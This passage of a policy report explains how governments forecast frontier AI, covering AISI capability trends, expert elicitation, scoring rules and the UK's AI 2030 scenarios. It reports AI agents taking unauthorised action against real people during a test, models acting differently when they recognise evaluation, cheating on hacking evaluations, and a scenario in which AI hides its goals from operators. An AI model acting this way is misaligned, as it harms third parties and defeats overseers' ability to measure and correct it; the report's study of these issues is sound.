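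AISI's measurements can also help officials estimate when a capability will spread. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, downloadable models would gain the abilities that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026 between August and November. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not match those two jumps so quickly, but defenders can still use the estimate to plan.

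### Can anyone predict a particular skill?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, but a health ministry may care more about whether the next model will have a specific skill, such as finding flaws in hospital software. Researchers have long disagreed about how well anyone can predict such skills from a model's scale, meaning its size and the computing power and data used to train it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called such abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted them. In arithmetic, for instance, scores were near zero for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

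Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has four digits and the model gets credit only if all four are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, its score is p^4. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 6% to 24% to 66%, which looks like a sudden leap. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests showed up under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. With partial credit, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked much smoother.

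This was a strong reply to the claim that the models themselves change abruptly, but it is less reassuring to a government because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A hacking program with one wrong line may do nothing, so the jump in the strict score is what matters to the hospital it targets. Tracking partial success is still useful because it can give warning before the strict score rises.

Later work has not fully settled the matter:

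- Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring.
- Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models.
- Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger ones would acquire the skill, for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.
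- Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed published data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as average scores rose. A forecast for a single skill therefore deserves much less confidence than one for the average. Single-skill forecasts work best when forecasters have already identified the skill, can score partial success, and are looking only a short way ahead. None of these methods identifies a skill that nobody has thought to measure.

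### What the scores leave out

Testers sometimes discover behaviour they were not testing for. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, and by late September it had a test measuring how often models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

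Test suites also become less useful as models improve. AISI's narrow tasks were already too easy for the best models by May 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Harder tasks take longer to write and need more of an expert's time to calibrate, so testers may fall behind just when the results matter most.

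A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI searched over 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. No model wrote that it intended to, but a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed models that underperformed without revealing it in writing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the organisation's name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions.

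Cheating can inflate scores, because a model that finds a loophole to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Although low token limits make scores too low, officials cannot assume that a score is the least a model can do, because undetected cheating may have raised it.

A trend based on public release dates can lag behind the capabilities of developers' newest models, because developers have a model before they release it and may keep improving it after outside testers have finished. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which completed a simulated network attack that no model had managed before. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model three months ahead of the public frontier would have a time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the best public model's,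 and one six months ahead about 2.4 times as long. Testing before release narrows this gap only for models that developers choose to share with testers.

### Testing in the United States

American testing is also voluntary, and much less of it is public. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for it. The center was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. It makes agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests focused on hacking, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, and in July 2026 it and AISI jointly found that the Chinese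 model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

The centre also works with companies to build tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. Scale kept the questions themselves private so that developers could not train models on them. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

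But the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

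In August 2026, the White House finalised its own voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

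Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and published test questions soon end up in training data. But AISI publishes its trends and explains how it calculates them, so that outsiders can find mistakes and other governments can use the results. If the American results stay secret, Congress and US allies will have to plan without them.

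American policy may also affect what AISI can measure. In September 2026, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If hacking ability doubles about every five months, even a few weeks of review would noticeably shorten the warning that early testing is meant to give.

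## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

AISI can measure the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, but nobody has a series of past results to predict whether someone will start an epidemic with a chatbot's help. For questions like that, governments use *expert elicitation*, a structured way to collect judgements, often probabilities, from people who know the subject.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often under- or overestimates technological progress. It warned that forecasters may come from too narrow a pool, and may leave out regulation, public acceptance or what people could do by combining several AI systems. It recommended using forecasts alongside qualitative insight.

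Experts gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that ranged from 2025 to never. Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The dates varied partly because the experts disagreed about the technology and partly because they defined AGI differently. A minister who sees only the range cannot tell how much of it comes from each cause.

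### The procedure, step by step

The organisers first write a question whose answer can be checked later, with an exact date, a threshold and a source. For example, they might ask "Will any model score above 90% on this named test by 31 December 2028, according to the test's makers?" rather than "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?", which lacks an exact date, a threshold and a source.

Even specialists can word a forecasting question too narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access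 to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. A department that wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all would have needed a broader question.

With an earlier LEAP question, the problem was how the institute reported the answers. The question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that rapid progress will get 23% of the votes, and so lose, gives the same answer as one who is very unsure of the result. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as the comments on *Introducing LEAP* show.

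Next, each participant writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. They do this privately because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. For quantities, organisers should ask for a range as well as a best guess. LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030 but gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%, and a planner may find the lower number more useful.

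The participants then see one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and revise their answers, again in private. The reasons matter most, because participants who see only the average may just drift towards it. Learning that a colleague has run the relevant experiment, for example, gives someone grounds to change their mind.

The organisers combine the revised estimates, usually by taking the median or the mean. For small risks, this choice can affect the result more than anything said in the discussion. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 4.3%. The organisers should therefore choose the method before they see the answers, and publish the spread of estimates.

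Finally, once the outcome is known, the organisers score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − outcome)^2

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

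Scoring forecasts by squared error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, her expected score is (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

### Delphi, IDEA and tournaments

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary, and the panellists answer again, usually until their views settle. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating, but the rounds are slow and people drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a newer version that uses generative AI to help with both problems. Organisers may also mistake agreement for accuracy, because panellists in the minority may have given in only because they were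 tired of explaining their views.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and exchange evidence, and does not try to reach agreement. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these arithmetically.

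In a forecasting tournament, many people answer many questions over months or years, and the organisers rank them by score. The "superforecasters" came from a tournament run by the US intelligence community's research agency, in which most questions were about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mainly for people who came in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the tournament's years.

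| Method | How participants interact | What the organisers get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | A consensus, or a map of the remaining disagreement | Slow; people may conform |
| IDEA | Private estimate, discussion, second private estimate | A combined estimate with a range | Needs a skilled facilitator |
| Tournament | Alone or in teams, with frequent revisions | Combined forecasts and a record of who was accurate | Needs many questions that resolve soon |

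A department with a month and a dozen experts should probably use the IDEA protocol. A forecasting tournament takes longer, but it lets officials see which forecasters have been accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of these methods on catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting AI, nuclear, biological and climate risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts.

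So far, 38 of the 172 questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
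| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes were not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. The participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

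Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but not by enough to show that it beat the trend. A department should therefore draw the trend line before it pays for a panel, and then ask the panel for reasons to depart from the trend.

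### Biology

In the institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%. The organisers then asked how this would change if AI reached certain milestones. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong.

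Most participants expected models to reach that milestone after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on questions about virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

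The study also estimated how much precautions could reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The exact figures are doubtful, but the comparison suggests which measures might give a government the most protection.

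Forecasters made the opposite error about practical help, overestimating it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who know most about laboratory work, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. A panel should therefore get separate questions about what a model scores on a test and what people manage to do with it.

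### The continuing panel

LEAP began in June 2025, with monthly surveys planned through 2028. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, and it also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The panel makes the argument about AGI dates more precise by defining AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rather than 50%, because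 the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees.

The panel's early forecasts of AI capabilities were much too slow. In 2025 the median expert expected models to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student days. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a panel member who also underestimated progress, explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. AISI's doubling times for hacking depended on the same choice between trends. Todd and most other forecasters did better on the wider economy, since they expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

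A forecast's score also depends heavily on the question, as an example from mathematics shows. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, which Todd cites. If that counts as a yes, the 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although few people expected the result so soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Counted the same way, that forecast gets a much worse score of 0.90. Officials who care about timing should ask about several dates, because a forecast for a single distant date can score well even if it is badly wrong about the timing.

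The median also hides a lot of disagreement. On the same question, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

Knight's fire insurer could check its estimates because it had thousands of similar houses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the probability of that result was 0.99^100, or 37%. If the true chance was 3%, three times the forecast, the probability was 0.97^100, or about 5%. The result is evidence for 1% over 3%, but it took 100 independent events to get even that much evidence.

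A decade without an AI-enabled epidemic would hardly help governments choose between the biology study's two estimates of the risk, 0.3% and 1.5% a year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of such a decade is 97% on the lower estimate and 86% on the higher one.

The Brier score does not help much either. In a year without an epidemic, the two forecasts score 0.000009 and 0.000225. In a year with one, they score 0.994 and 0.970. The fivefold difference between the forecasts might decide whether a country stockpiles vaccines, but it never changes the score by more than about 0.02. A logarithmic score would separate them more sharply, but only after an epidemic. Until a disaster happens, a forecaster who gives every disaster a probability of zero has a perfect score. This is partly why the no-change rule did so well in the 2022 tournament, where many questions were about unlikely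 events that did not happen.

A possible workaround is to find out who is accurate on ordinary questions and trust their forecasts of rare events. The tournament's organisers tested this and found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so the most accurate participants had no distinctive view of those risks that a government could adopt.

Benchmarks may eventually become more useful for testing forecasters' broader views about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who doesn't think benchmarks measure what matters can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away.

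### The missing branch

A forecasting question has to describe an event, so a list of questions cannot include an unknown unknown. This would matter less if people assigned enough probability to whatever the list omits. *Fault Trees* (1978), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested whether people do this.

The researchers showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, fuel system, ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". The participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems".

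Another group saw a shorter diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, based on the first group's answers. The second group put it at 14% and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Edward Hirt and John Castellan later argued that some people stretch the remaining branches to cover the missing causes, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. If so, the participants' mistake was smaller than it looked, but anyone who took their estimates at face value would still underestimate the missing causes.

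Drivers have generally heard of ignition systems, and the shorter diagram just didn't bring them to mind. With frontier AI, the missing branch may be something nobody on the panel has heard of. If a health ministry gets careful probabilities for virology help, toxin design and attacks on hospital networks, it will be tempted to assume that the probability of everything else is small, and the experiment suggests that its experts will be too.

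### What forecasters can do about it

A catch-all question covers a type of harm whatever its cause. In its 2026 risk survey, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. This kind of question has an advantage over a list of named threats because it includes disasters that nobody has imagined.

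But people probably still arrive at the number by thinking of examples. The panel's most common examples were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The organisers could run a simple check based on the car experiment, giving half the panel the catch-all question and the other half a list of causes ending in "anything else". If the two totals differ greatly, the list is affecting the answers.

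Conditional questions avoid some of the uncertainty about timing. LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A police force can plan for both without knowing which will happen. But these figures do not show that faster progress would cause the extra $24 billion because, as Alexander points out, a conditional forecast also reflects anything that tends to accompany the condition. For example, people might do more of their business online in a world with rapid AI progress, giving criminals more to steal.

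People may also fail to update as they said they would. The biology experts had put the 2028 epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it did in April 2025. Later that year, the 77 forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study gave a median of 0.3% for much the same event. They were a different group, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. But their forecasts would have given little support to a government that had planned to treat the milestone as a fivefold rise in risk.

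Researchers can also use conditional questions to find out what would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views the most. This is a good model for officials faced with two camps of experts because it gives them a list of things to watch.

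Frequent surveys limit the harm from forecasts that underestimate the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, LEAP asked experts for the length of software task that AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. An annual survey would have left officials with an outdated forecast for months. Surveying the same people each time also helps show whether the results changed because experts changed their minds or because different experts responded.

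AI models can now update forecasts at almost any interval. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that shows the median of four leading models' forecasts. At launch, the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from LEAP's experts. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

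The case for taking such numbers seriously is that models now do very well on ordinary questions. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test built by Karger, Bastani and colleagues. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be significant. Forecasting AI itself is harder. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated its progress every year, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

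People and models cannot update a forecast for an event that nobody has asked about. LEAP has sometimes invited free-text answers, for instance about AI's cognitive limitations, and based later questions on the most common replies. One reader suggested also ending each survey with an optional request for further thoughts. A government looking for capabilities that are missing from the survey questions should do this, and look especially closely at answers that only one person gave.

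## Building scenarios where probabilities cannot be given

Forecasters need questions whose answers can later be checked against what happened, and much of what governments want to know about AI in 2030 cannot be put in that form. The effect of a new capability depends on who has access to it, how far people trust it and what other countries do, and experts disagree too much about these things to give useful probabilities. Scenarios do not need probabilities because officials use them to test plans, not to predict events.

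The Government Office for Science has written two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, one in 2023 and one in 2026, and explained how it made them. AI has since changed fast enough to test some of the office's assumptions.

### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of preparations for the Bletchley summit and had help from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and government. The team listed 27 factors that might shape AI's future and grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, meaning they are important and hard to predict. These were capability, access to the models, safety, the level of use, and the geopolitical setting.

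The team then described two extremes for each. For capability, the low end was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and the high end was an early form of AGI that could set its own goals and improve itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2^5 = 32 combinations

That is too many scenarios to use, so the team checked each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties and dropped the combinations it found implausible or incoherent. Planners call this general morphological analysis.

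Suppose the team decides that low capability cannot occur with high use. This removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2^3 = 8 ways. Suppose it also decides that unsafe AI cannot occur with high international cooperation. This also rules out eight combinations, but two of them were already removed, so 18 remain.

In the real exercise, 13 combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting. These five were meant to be good test cases, not necessarily the most likely futures. The writers then turned each one into a story of how the world might get there by 2030 and scored it from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

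This process is less objective than the arithmetic makes it look. One judgement about one pair of outcomes can remove a quarter of the possible futures, so it matters who makes that judgement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that also used morphological analysis for AI scenarios, says that others could not apply its mix of tools and judgement everywhere. The Government Office for Science admits that its experts worked quickly and may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

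### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science worked with AISI and the science department on the new set of scenarios, published on 15 June 2026. It rewrote all the evidence but kept most of the structure. Reviewers pointed out that the 2023 team had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs, so the office added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty. The office also moved shortages of chips and data from access to capability, because they affect capability more directly.

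The scores below come from the scenario narratives. A higher score means more of the thing named, so 5 for security means AI is mostly safe and 5 for displacement means it replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
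| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall and most firms give AI little autonomy. Open Frontier has the same level of technology as Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides its own goals while it runs critical services.

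An annex explains how these differ from the 2023 stories:

- Slow Burn replaces "AI Disappoints", because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. Developers could still find new uses for existing models.
- Open Frontier replaces "AI Wild West". Its capability score drops from 3 to 1, so that it represents a slowdown, and it gives more room to the benefits of open models.
- Augmented Growth is new. The 2023 team had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and the Office wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities.
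- Transformation Economy replaces "AI Disrupts the Workforce". Adoption rises from 3 to 5, since AI can hardly displace workers across the economy unless many firms adopt it.
- Take-Off merges two stories about very advanced AI. Compared with the closer of the two, security falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1, which puts misaligned AI and an arms race at the centre.

The old and new scores are not strictly comparable, because the Office also redefined the ends of the scales. In 2023 a capability score of 1 meant a system that waits for requests, but in 2026 it means one that writes nearly all code. In the annex, Slow Burn's access score rises from 1 to 2, while the narrative gives it 3, so the numbers are worth checking against the text before use.

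### What the scenarios leave out

The Office assigns no likelihoods to its five scenarios, which saves it from inventing numbers and discourages departments from preparing only for the most likely one. But its key findings include some judgements of likelihood. The Office expects frontier AI to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Careful readers could infer that the Office thinks Open Frontier is one of the less likely scenarios, but anyone reading quickly will probably give all five equal weight.

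The stories also contain no new policy from the UK government, since a department cannot test a policy in a world that already has it. This makes them less realistic. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and there are large protests, yet British ministers do nothing new. Other governments do act. In Take-Off, for instance, China has nationalised its AI sector.

The five scenarios cover very little of what the framework allows. Its six uncertainties give 64 combinations if each has two extremes, and 15,625 if each has five scores. The most serious gap is at the top of the capability scale. Only Take-Off scores 5 for capability, and its leading AI system deceives its operators. If a plan fails in Take-Off, officials cannot easily tell whether it failed because the AI was so capable or because it was hostile. A scenario with equally capable but secure AI would help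 them tell which was responsible. The set also lacks a scenario with high capability and low adoption, which the Office accepts is possible if laws, culture or limited access hold adoption back.

The Office describes its framing as "techno-political" and suggests that departments themselves look further into job quality, loneliness, inequality and education. The stories include some social change, such as young people who depend on AI companions, or campaigners who argue for AI rights on the basis of machine consciousness. But social change has no scale of its own, so the team did not deliberately vary it. A department for schools or social care will have to do much of this analysis itself.

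### Testing one policy in two scenarios

To stress-test a policy, officials take each scenario and ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Suppose a health department plans to give hospitals 30 days to fix any serious software flaw, and to sign a five-year contract with one American developer whose model will search for the flaws.

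In Open Frontier, the thirty-day deadline is the main weakness. Attackers can download models almost as good as the best, AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attack generally outpaces defence. Thirty days is a long time to leave a flaw open when criminals can use a model to find it too. The contract would only waste money, because competition has made AI cheap and an open-weight model could do most of the work. The department would have to choose that model carefully, since Chinese suppliers set the standards in much of the world and their customers depend on them for security.

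In Transformation Economy, two American companies have nearly the whole market and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Most attackers have weaker tools than the hospitals, so 30 days may be tolerable, but a successful attack would do more damage because services rely more on AI. The main problem is the contract, because continued access to the best systems can depend on a country's geopolitical alignment, and a supplier with only one rival can raise its price at renewal. If the service stopped, hospitals might also struggle to find people to take over, because entry-level hiring has collapsed in many sectors.

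The department can now improve the plan without deciding which future is more likely. A break clause and a tested backup supplier would help in both scenarios. The deadline could shorten as open-weight models catch up, and AISI already measures that gap. Some changes help in one scenario and hurt in another, and the department needs further methods to choose between them.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has used the scenarios to examine how AI could affect patients, staff and equity. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible.

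Assuming high capability is reasonable, but it led the department to drop Open Frontier, the only scenario with an access score above 3 and therefore the one in which powerful models are easiest to get. As a result, the exercise may have missed the weakness in the 30-day deadline. The department could have kept the assumption and added a scenario with high capability and open access.

### A lower bound that did not last

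Slow Burn and Open Frontier both use the lowest capability setting for 2030. At this level, AI automates many digital tasks and supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". It is also not fully reliable, struggles with long, open-ended tasks and does not keep learning after release.

On 6 October 2026, less than four months after the Office published this, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So it solved or made progress on about 9% of them with very little help.

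In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes these proofs and a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The three researchers who posted the algorithm said that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed the same month.

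People still chose the problems, and in the network case they tidied up the result. But the main ideas came from the models, so the setting's assumption that AI cannot drive breakthroughs no longer holds in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Its other assumptions may still hold, because a proof does not show that a model keeps learning after release or can manage an open-ended project.

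The Office had come fairly close. Even in its slow scenarios, AI beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and optimisation. But the Office included mathematics among those fields only at the next level up.

That was a narrow mistake, but the Office had meant this setting as the low end of what was plausible for 2030, and it proved too low within months. The Office had tried to prevent this by describing outcomes in 2030 rather than individual models, which become outdated quickly, but that does not help if a single model can already do what the low end rules out.

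Firms can stop using AI and countries can stop cooperating, but developers are unlikely to forget how to build a model. The lower bound for capability in 2030 should therefore be at least what exists today, which scenario writers may not know because some models, like OpenAI's, are unreleased when they write. The Office thanks 16 outside experts by name but lists only one, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, as working for one of the American companies it names as leading developers.

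Slow Burn is still useful because progress could slow after 2028, as in the story, and firms could still be reluctant to use AI. But a department should correct the sentence about breakthroughs and repeat any test that relied on it. For example, a security agency may have run a test that assumed only a human mathematician could find a new way to break a code before 2030.

Readers can check a scenario's bounds against later results, even though they can't score the scenario like a forecast because it has no probability. Scenario writers could make this easier by stating what result would violate each bound and naming someone to look for it every three months.

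### The OECD's narrower start

In March 2025, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures debated how much a scenario should cover while discussing a proposal for four levels of AI capability, from a plateau to transformative advances. According to the OECD (2025), several members objected that this was too linear because the future also depends on who controls AI, how people use it and how governments regulate it. Others replied that scenarios need limits so that people can compare them rigorously. The compromise was to work in stages, starting with technical capability alone and adding the context later.

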